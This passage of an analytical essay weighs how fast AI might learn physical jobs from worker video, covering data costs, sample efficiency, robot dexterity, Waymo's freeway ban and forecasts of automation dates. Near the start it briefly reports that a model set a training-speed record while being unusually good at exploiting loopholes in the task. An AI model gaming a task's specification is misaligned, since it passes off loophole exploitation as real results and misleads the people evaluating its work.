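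AI does not seem to have reached that point. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen this method, and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

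*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both answers.

AI does better when the goal is a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a speed record for training a small image-recognition model to 94 per cent accuracy on one chip, and that it was also unusually good at exploiting loopholes in the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in tests at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and adds that the abilities are getting harder to measure.

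Cotra and Denain, also for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, so two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power may have taken effect at once. If so, the pace should drop again once OpenAI has caught up.

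*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a similar doubt about a broader index of ability. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents were too weak then. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

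Pretraining loss doesn't capture that benefit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore be faster or slower than the loss suggests. Forethought's plan depends most on how much a model learns from each example, which none of these results measures directly.

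A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter questioned the essay's order of events. Good researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, and in a fast-moving field they must do so from few examples. AI might therefore need to learn as sample-efficiently as a person before the explosion could start, whereas Forethought expects the explosion to produce that ability. Forethought's answer is that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that AI working alone could compensate with constant testing and very long thinking. The case studies fit the reader's worry better, since the agents managed the engineering and failed at the open-ended part, but two papers are not much evidence.

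### Whether a learning method works everywhere

Forethought argues that if AI invents a much better learning method using tasks inside a data centre, the method could also work for jobs like plumbing. Trained models often fail outside the area they trained in, but that doesn't mean the method that trained them would fail there too. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text and now also works on images, sound and robot control.

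The distinction is sound, and it removes the simplest objection. But the plan also needs the method to be efficient in new areas, and a method can work in a new area without being efficient there. AlphaZero moved easily from chess to Go because both games have exact rules and a clear winner. The Transformer works on robots, but robot companies still collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data to train it.

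Forethought's best example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. AI companies could do better than evolution, because they can test a learning method on new tasks and revise it. Forethought suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then trying it on computer games, specialist accounting software, awkward government IT systems and a few physical tasks.

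This makes quick progress plausible for work done on a computer. The brain is a weaker precedent for physical work, because it developed among real objects and later turned out to cope with symbols, whereas the plan starts with digital tasks and moves to physical ones. All the digital tasks also share conveniences that plumbing lacks, since a computer can record everything that happens and restart the task exactly as it was. Even a few physical tasks in the tests would help a lot by exposing any method that depends on those conveniences.

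ARC-AGI-3 gives an early indication of how well a model learns in new surroundings. It is a set of puzzle games that the model has never seen, and it measures how efficiently the model uses its moves compared with people. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports scores of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official set-up and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense what no longer fitted into its input. Part of its apparent weakness as a learner was therefore poor memory, which engineers fixed without inventing a new learning method.

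### How sample-efficient the learner has to be

Forethought sees four ways to make models as sample-efficient as people: better training methods, better in-context learning, training data that AI generates from a few real examples, and an entirely new approach. It is unsure about the first but more confident in the second, provided that models can store what they learn as internal states instead of words.

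People show that such efficiency is possible, but they don't start from nothing. An 18-year-old apprentice who begins the 8,000 hours it takes to learn plumbing has already spent about 105,000 waking hours in the physical world. The apprentice also has hands that evolved together with the brain that controls them.

A developer has to provide the equivalent of a long childhood only once and can then use it for every job, so it is less of an obstacle to Forethought's plan than it seems. Robots' hands are a bigger problem, because a better learning method can't supply sensations that their fingers don't produce.

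Two AI researchers, Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, have disagreed about whether sample efficiency is the right thing to measure. Byrnes finds the term misleading because people often do things that nobody has done before, for which there are no samples. He also thinks that people who expect AI to develop from language models have an odd picture of learning. To teach an AI to run a restaurant, they imagine gathering emails and files from many successful owners, or building a simulated restaurant for practice. No restaurant owner learned that way, and gathering the material can be slow, expensive or impossible.

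Greenblatt agrees that the difference is real but doubts it will much affect how fast AI progresses. Whenever something is learned, one can still compare how much an AI and a person learn from the same data. He also thinks people would build training material for themselves if, like AI, they could learn something once and use it in many places. For a job as easy as running a restaurant, he expects human-level AI probably wouldn't need such material.

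Greenblatt seems right that the comparison is meaningful, at least for routine work. But Forethought's own plan, which involves filming 1,000 people, is the kind of data project Byrnes describes. A new restaurant manager can call the fish supplier to ask why a delivery is late, whereas a model learning from recordings gets that answer only if someone on film happened to ask.

The plan also allows for a model that learns much less efficiently than a person. It provides 667,000 hours of recordings for each job, 83 times the 8,000 hours of an apprenticeship. A model that already had the general knowledge of an 18-year-old could therefore learn 1/83 as much from each hour as an apprentice does and still become a plumber. The imaginary plumbing model that needed 8 million hours would have to become 12 times more efficient to learn the job from the plan's recordings.

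### Six hundred million hours

The US government classifies work into roughly 900 occupations in its statistics. With 1,000 people in each, the plan needs 900,000 people and 600 million hours of recordings.

This is about 600 times what the Chinese data company Mifeng had produced by the end of August. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a 凤凰网 article about garment workers who wear cameras at their sewing machines, reports that Mifeng had just passed a million hours, covering more than 500 narrow tasks. It also reports that the retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people.

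JD's plan suggests that finding people is easier than getting each of them to film for long. It involves two thirds as many people as Forethought's, but they would film for an average of only 17 hours each. Forethought's volunteers would have to film for 667 hours each, wearing the camera through every working day for four months.

Supply is growing very quickly from this small base. The data company Maxinsights, which pays people to wear cameras at home, went from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue within a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. Mifeng's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, said in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026) that the company expected to reach 10 million hours by the end of the year. He thinks AI for physical work will eventually need hundreds of millions of hours, and that even 100 million would be very hard to reach by simply enlarging present operations.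 Yao sells data, so he has a reason to estimate high, but his figure is of the same order of magnitude as Forethought's.

Companies can start filming before the explosion. If they collected 20 million hours in 2027 and doubled the amount each year, their total would pass 600 million hours in 2031, and a better learner could use the existing footage immediately. But companies film the tasks buyers want now, such as household chores and sewing, so the footage would include very little of other work, such as dentistry.

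At this scale, processing time matters again. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, 600 million hours of video is about 550 trillion tokens. Processing them at the pace assumed earlier for DeepSeek's training run would take 4.6 years. To finish in a month, a developer would need about 55 times as much computing power. Alternatively, an encoder that described each frame in 22 tokens would cut the time to under five months without more computing power.

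### What the film would cost

An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and that preparing the footage for robot training costs another 500 to 700, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At those rates, 600 million hours would cost 360 to 480 billion yuan, or $54 to $72 billion at the exchange rate of 20 yuan to $3 used in Scroll.in's report on people who film their chores.

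The result depends on how much the model learns from each hour. The table shows the same calculation for learners ten times more and ten times less sample-efficient than the plan requires.

| Sample efficiency | Hours per job | Hours for 900 jobs | People filming for four months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times better | 67,000 | 60 million | 90,000 | $5–7 billion |
| As in the plan | 667,000 | 600 million | 900,000 | $54–72 billion |
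| Ten times worse | 6.7 million | 6 billion | 9 million | $540–720 billion |

A few large companies could pay for the whole project with the better learner, but with the worse one it would need 9 million people, or more than three years of work from the original 900,000. It would need even more people or time if returns stayed log-linear, as they are in today's robot studies.

Most of the money goes on preparing the footage, which may get cheaper. Forethought expects its learner to cope with messy data, as people do. If it could use unprepared footage, the cost in the middle row would fall to about $9 billion. A more efficient learner would then save money by needing both fewer hours of footage and less preparation per hour.

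Market prices are already lower than ChinaTalk's estimate. 易 reports that data recorded without a robot sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which would put the plan at $9 to $27 billion. The two figures may describe different products, since buyers who commission film can choose the lighting, background and exact movements. Recordings made with real robots sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, so film made to order may not be much cheaper than robot data.

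These are also Chinese prices, mostly for work that needs no qualifications. The person Scroll.in interviewed earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her housework. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. At that rate, the labour alone would cost $90 billion for all 900,000 people. Forethought's volunteers would be doing their normal jobs, though, so a developer might have to pay only for the inconvenience. The garment workers in 易's article get 10 yuan an hour on top of their wages.

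### What the recordings leave out

Some collection centres also measure force, which cameras can't record. 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* describes people folding clothes and making beds while cameras and sensors record how they hold each object and how much force they use. Equipping 900,000 people with these sensors would cost more than giving them only cameras, and sensor gloves might interfere with their work.

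Video helps robots a good deal, even though it doesn't record touch. 易 reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, which raised the model's average progress on 72 tasks from 50 to 70 per cent. Those hours covered many jobs but were only about 60 per cent of what the plan provides for a single job. With average progress at 70 per cent, the model still leaves many tasks unfinished.

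Video shows what people do, but usually not why. A plumber who looks at a damp patch and then goes upstairs to check the bath may have ruled out three other causes without saying so. A screen recording of someone filling in a spreadsheet also leaves out the reasoning. A developer could pay people to explain their reasoning aloud, but that slows them down, and people are often poor at explaining what they do by habit.

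Current models may be missing some of this knowledge even in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the models have read far more than any employee. This result doesn't show that a lack of unspoken knowledge is the cause, but office work should be the easiest place for the plan to succeed, because it is the cheapest work to record and doesn't require robots.

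An emergency that a plumber meets once in a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, should turn up about eight times in 667,000 hours. One that happens once in 333 years of work should turn up once on average, with a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear at all. Pilots and power-station operators train for rare emergencies in simulators, and a model could too, if somebody has already thought of the emergency and built it into the simulator.

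Four months of filming would also miss some seasonal work. Plumbers who filmed from May to August would record no frozen pipes, and accountants' recordings might not include the tax deadline. Some mistakes would show up only after filming ended, because feedback is delayed. Longer or staggered filming would cover the missing seasons at little extra cost, but it would use up most of Forethought's year.

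Robot makers told Yicai Global that the data they buy vary in quality and that sites built for collecting data lack the complexity of actual factories (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). Forethought's plan avoids the second problem by filming people at their own jobs, but this requires their employers' permission.

### Whether firms and workers would agree

Forethought regards permission to use companies' data as a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to collect it. A company's working methods may be what sets it apart from its competitors, and the developer of an AI that learned them could sell them to everyone. Firms that sell AI to businesses commonly promise never to train on their customers' data.

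Forethought's first answer is that an AI company could pay more for the data than the firm could ever earn by keeping it, because the resulting AI would be useful across the economy. Forethought admits in a footnote that such deals can still fail. It imagines a sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9, and an equal split would give each company $3. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the third company could take $4 of that because nobody could do without it. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the other two sell.

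The second answer is an exclusive deal, in which the AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. Forethought finds this more convincing. But an exclusive deal gives up the pooled data that provided 300 years of experience in four months. A firm with 20 plumbers records 40,000 hours a year and would need 17 years to collect 667,000 hours. If the AI could learn from 8,000 hours, as an apprentice does, the firm would have enough in ten weeks. Exclusive deals can therefore replace pooled data only if the AI learns almost as efficiently as a human, whereas pooling would let it use 83 times as many hours as an apprentice.

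Exclusive deals are already common in the market for training video. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk found that customers who order video to their own specifications may forbid the seller to supply it to anyone else. If every AI developer insisted on exclusivity, each would need its own footage of 900 occupations.

Forethought expects competition to reduce the resistance, because once one firm in an industry uses AI, its rivals will have to use it too to stay in business. That seems likely for parcel sorting or bookkeeping. The argument applies much less to public hospitals, courts and schools, which don't go out of business if they automate later than others. Forethought limits its forecast to competitive industries. It also doubts that privacy law will be a strong barrier, since companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers. But a head camera that records a plumber's hands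 also records the customer's kitchen, and the customer hasn't signed an agreement to share that data.

So far, workers have agreed quite readily to be filmed. In 易's article, nearly everyone at the garment factory soon wore a camera, and many didn't care where the film went. Others understand what the filming could lead to. One person in 钛媒体's report on housework said, while queuing for a turn, that robots would do all the work in future and the workers would have to look for new jobs again.

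These people need the money and have little bargaining power. Surgeons and electricians have licences, professional bodies and more to lose. The plan needs 1,000 people from every occupation, so 501 refusals in an occupation with 1,500 members would leave it short.

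## Forecasts of physical skill and how they have fared

Forethought's one-year estimate starts after an intelligence explosion that hasn't happened, so nobody can check it yet. Other forecasters have given dates or probabilities for physical skills, and the oldest of these forecasts is more than three years old.

### A model Ferrari by 2030

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast has a million copies of a model gaining 2,500 years of experience a day, but it is much more cautious about physical work. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari on its own, a test he took from the forecasting site Metaculus. He cited the cost of physical data and the fact that evolution has made people very good at handling objects, which gives machines a higher standard to match.

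In the same forecast, Steinhardt expected the 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. AI seems to have reached that level about four years early, judging by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to produce. The Ferrari prediction still has four years to run.

A model kit is hard for a robot to assemble mainly because it has so many steps. If a kit had 500 steps and the robot had to get every one right, a 99 per cent success rate per step would let it finish fewer than one kit in a hundred. It would need a rate of about 99.86 per cent to have an even chance of finishing. But if it could spot and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99 per cent rate would give it a 61 per cent chance.

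GPT-6.2 Astra's 41 per cent success rate on XDOF's tasks, such as tying a knot in a rope, is far below that. But the best score there doubled in two months, and a general-purpose model achieved it, as Steinhardt's prediction requires. His estimate of 40 per cent now looks rather low. Even so, a robot that finished one Ferrari might have needed fifty attempts, which would make it too unreliable to build one every day.

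### Forethought's order of events

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from May 2025, forecasts that AI will automate mental work first and physical work later and more slowly, but it gives no date. Mental work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, while data on physical work are expensive to gather. Forethought also estimates that AI training methods double in efficiency in a year or less, and that robot technology does so in one to four years.

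The order has held so far. AI has proved famous theorems, while no model in Artificial Analysis' test could leave a single item of laundry in a washing machine. It is less clear that physical skill improves more slowly. Robot hardware changes slowly, but XDOF's result shows that a better general-purpose model can greatly improve robots' performance within months.

Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots take over the work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. Forethought estimates that this could make each worker twice as productive and each firm three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

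The threefold gain for firms seems the weakest of these estimates, because it comes from comparing the best firms with the average. The best firms may also have better machines and products, which advice alone can't supply. But this stage could help robots learn, because plumbers who wore cameras to get advice would also record the video needed for Forethought's later plan.

### Brooks on dexterity

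Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more sceptical. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argues that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars that investors are spending on their training. Scientific American quotes his prediction that the first profitable use of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" is more than ten years away. Six months before Brooks's essay, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the same technology "a few-years-away problem".

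Touch is a large part of Brooks's case. Fortune (2025) cites the human hand's 17,000 receptors for light touch, while Inference Magazine mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Goldberg's 100,000-year gap concerns the amount of data. If Brooks is right, developers are collecting the wrong kind of data, and another million hours of video would not help much.

Google DeepMind's results from July partly support him. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the threads, which people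 do largely by feel. With two-fingered grippers, though, the model succeeded at 90 per cent of precise insertions. Grippers have far fewer than 17,000 touch receptors, so some precise work must not require that many.

Brooks's ten-year prediction runs until 2035 and is about profit as well as learning. By Forethought's figures, a humanoid costs about $100,000 and an American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that did one worker's job for one shift a day would pay for itself in two and a half years, and one that worked three shifts would need ten months. At half a person's speed, both times would double. A clumsy robot could therefore prove Brooks wrong if it were cheap enough, and he would still be right if robots became dexterous but were too slow or too dangerous to use profitably. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and most kitchens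 are too small for that.

Brooks also expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's machines. Forethought similarly expects robot makers to eventually move away from the human shape. Brooks's scepticism is about current robots and how companies train them.

### Ninety-six per cent in a car factory

In November Google DeepMind released another model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable of its kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that, in a trial on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid with five-fingered hands picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a success rate of 96 per cent.

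The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be known. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, while with 960 in 1,000 it is probably between 95 and 97 per cent.

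Whether 96 per cent is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each attempt saves s minutes of human work when the robot takes it over, p is the robot's success rate, and each failure costs somebody c minutes. The robot saves labour if:

(1 − p) × c < s

If the robot sorts one bracket a minute with a 96 per cent success rate, it fails about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If each bracket it sorts saves a minute of work, the robot still saves labour when the average failure loses less than 25 minutes of work. Picking up a dropped bracket takes seconds, but a wrong bracket that reaches the assembly line could hold up hundreds of people. At a 99.6 per cent success rate, the limit rises to 250 minutes per failure.

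Sorting brackets also repeats the same few movements all day, so it is a good example of a common case. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, with more varied results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time is probably not yet worth using for that job.

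### Waymo and the construction closure

Waymo's driverless taxis have done far more real work. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Even so, California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrections. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped freeway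 rides in all its markets, having already halted them once in 2026.

The two records are compatible because rare situations can have little effect on an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and human drivers crash as often per mile there as elsewhere. If the cars were ten times as likely as people to crash at closures, they would have about 18.1 injury crashes instead of 18 for every 100 that people have, and the reduction would be 81.9 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

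Rare situations also provide few examples to learn from. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have come up about three times in Waymo's whole record. People cope with most strange roadworks the first time they see them, because they understand what cones and a waving worker are for. A language model can generate the same explanation, so text may help make up for the lack of examples, provided the car can connect the explanation to its camera images.

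Such gaps are more serious when many cars share the same training. A person who misreads a closure affects one car, but Waymo's cars may all misread it in the same way. Removing one car would leave the same fault in the others, so regulators applied the restriction to the whole fleet. A driving job therefore requires a low crash rate and also some minimum competence in situations that hardly affect that rate.

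### Whether people underestimated robots too

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked.

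| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
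| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026. Forecasters were more accurate about how much people would use AI at work, and they correctly predicted that AI would not yet have changed the economy much.

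None of these subjects is a physical skill, so the table doesn't show whether people also underestimated robots. It suggests that forecasts are least accurate where a program can check the answer and a better model is useful as soon as it is released, and neither is true of physical work. However, general-purpose models now control robots much better than they did a few months ago, and anyone who underestimated those models probably underestimated their effect on robots too.

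Todd had mistakenly thought an improvement from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark was small. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that improvement is as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent. People who see a robot fail 98 times out of 100 are likely to make the same mistake. When success rates are near 100 per cent, failures are a better measure of progress than successes. Going from 96 to 99.6 per cent removes nine failures out of ten, and in Dyna's and *Open-HumanWAM*'s scaling results, even much smaller reductions took ten times as much video.

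At least one forecast overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario expected, and they later revised that figure to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

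### Learning a skill and building enough robots

A forecast that "robots will do plumbing by 2035" could mean that a robot will be able to fit a pipe, or that there will be enough robots to fit most pipes. The difference hardly matters for software, because a company can run millions of copies of a model almost immediately after training it. Forethought points out that building millions of humanoid robots will still take years after somebody develops a perfect one.

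The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that once robots can build robots and AI directs the work, the first doubling might take about a year. One calculation finds that American factories produce about 48 cents' worth of output a year for each dollar of their buildings and machines. At that rate, the buildings and machines would take about two years to produce their own value, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

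The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back its price. If it worked day and night, twice as productively as an average person, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back $100,000 in five months. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years because building factories that quickly would be very expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about one year because AI would replace the people who now design and manage production. The calculation assumes that the robots can do every physical job as well as a person, so it gives no reason to think that robots will learn quickly.

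Robots should also get cheaper to make as factories gain experience. Forethought expects the robot population's growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the population. If there are a million robots when AI masters physical work, and the world has work for a billion, reaching a billion would take about ten doublings.

| How fast the number of robots doubles | Time from a million to a billion |
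|---|---|
| Every six years, as recently | 60 years |
| Every year | 10 years |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after each five doublings | 7.5 years |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after each three doublings | 5.4 years |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after each doubling | 2 years |

If AI learned every physical job in 2031, robots would do most of the work in 2033 on the last row and in 2091 on the first. Someone who confused AI's skill with the number of robots might see few robots in 2032 and conclude that AI had failed to learn, or watch a perfect demonstration in 2031 and expect the jobs to disappear within months.

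The two also affect each other. Demand for robots depends on their skill, and a larger fleet collects more data. But companies can build robots early and install the skill later. With 100 million suitable robots already in place, the times in the third and fourth rows of the table would fall to a little over three years.

Hardware can be a separate limit. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 40 kilograms with both hands, while the robot hands it lists can carry 4 and 9 kilograms. A robot with such hands couldn't free some seized nuts even if it had learned how. A reader of the article replied that people learn to steer almost any remote-controlled robot within hours, so a truly powerful AI should be able to do the same with existing machines.

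That reply is persuasive for jobs that people can already do by remote control. The operator supplies human judgement, so the machine can do at least whatever the operator manages with it. The phone-packing robots even outperformed the people who steered them. Robots lacked the skill for these jobs, but for the seized nut they may lack a good enough hand.

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Dwarkesh Patel had argued that poor sample efficiency and the inability to learn on the job would hold AI back, but in November 2026 he said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

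The ten-year difference arises partly because they are predicting different things. AI could match every expert long before there were enough robots to replace every worker. Suppose Patel is right about 2030 and AI must then learn physical jobs from film. Forethought's plan allows a year for this, but an AI that needed ten times as much film would take more than three years with the same people filming. If the number of robots then grew as in the last three rows of the table, full automation would come between about 2033 and 2041. It could come earlier if some of these steps overlapped, or later if adoption were slow.

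On these assumptions, data from the physical world account for one to about three of the ten years, and building robots for two to seven and a half. Patel and Erdil could therefore agree about how fast AI learns and still give dates ten years apart. They seem to disagree about learning as well. Erdil gave only about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the case for a faster timetable relies on mathematics, where a program can check a proof without waiting for a physical result.

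Physical data matters more to Patel's own date if "every field" includes surgery and plumbing, which AI would then have about four years to learn. At the pace of filming assumed earlier, companies would not have enough footage for Forethought's plan until 2031. They would have enough for a learner ten times more sample-efficient by the end of 2028, if they had filmed the right jobs.
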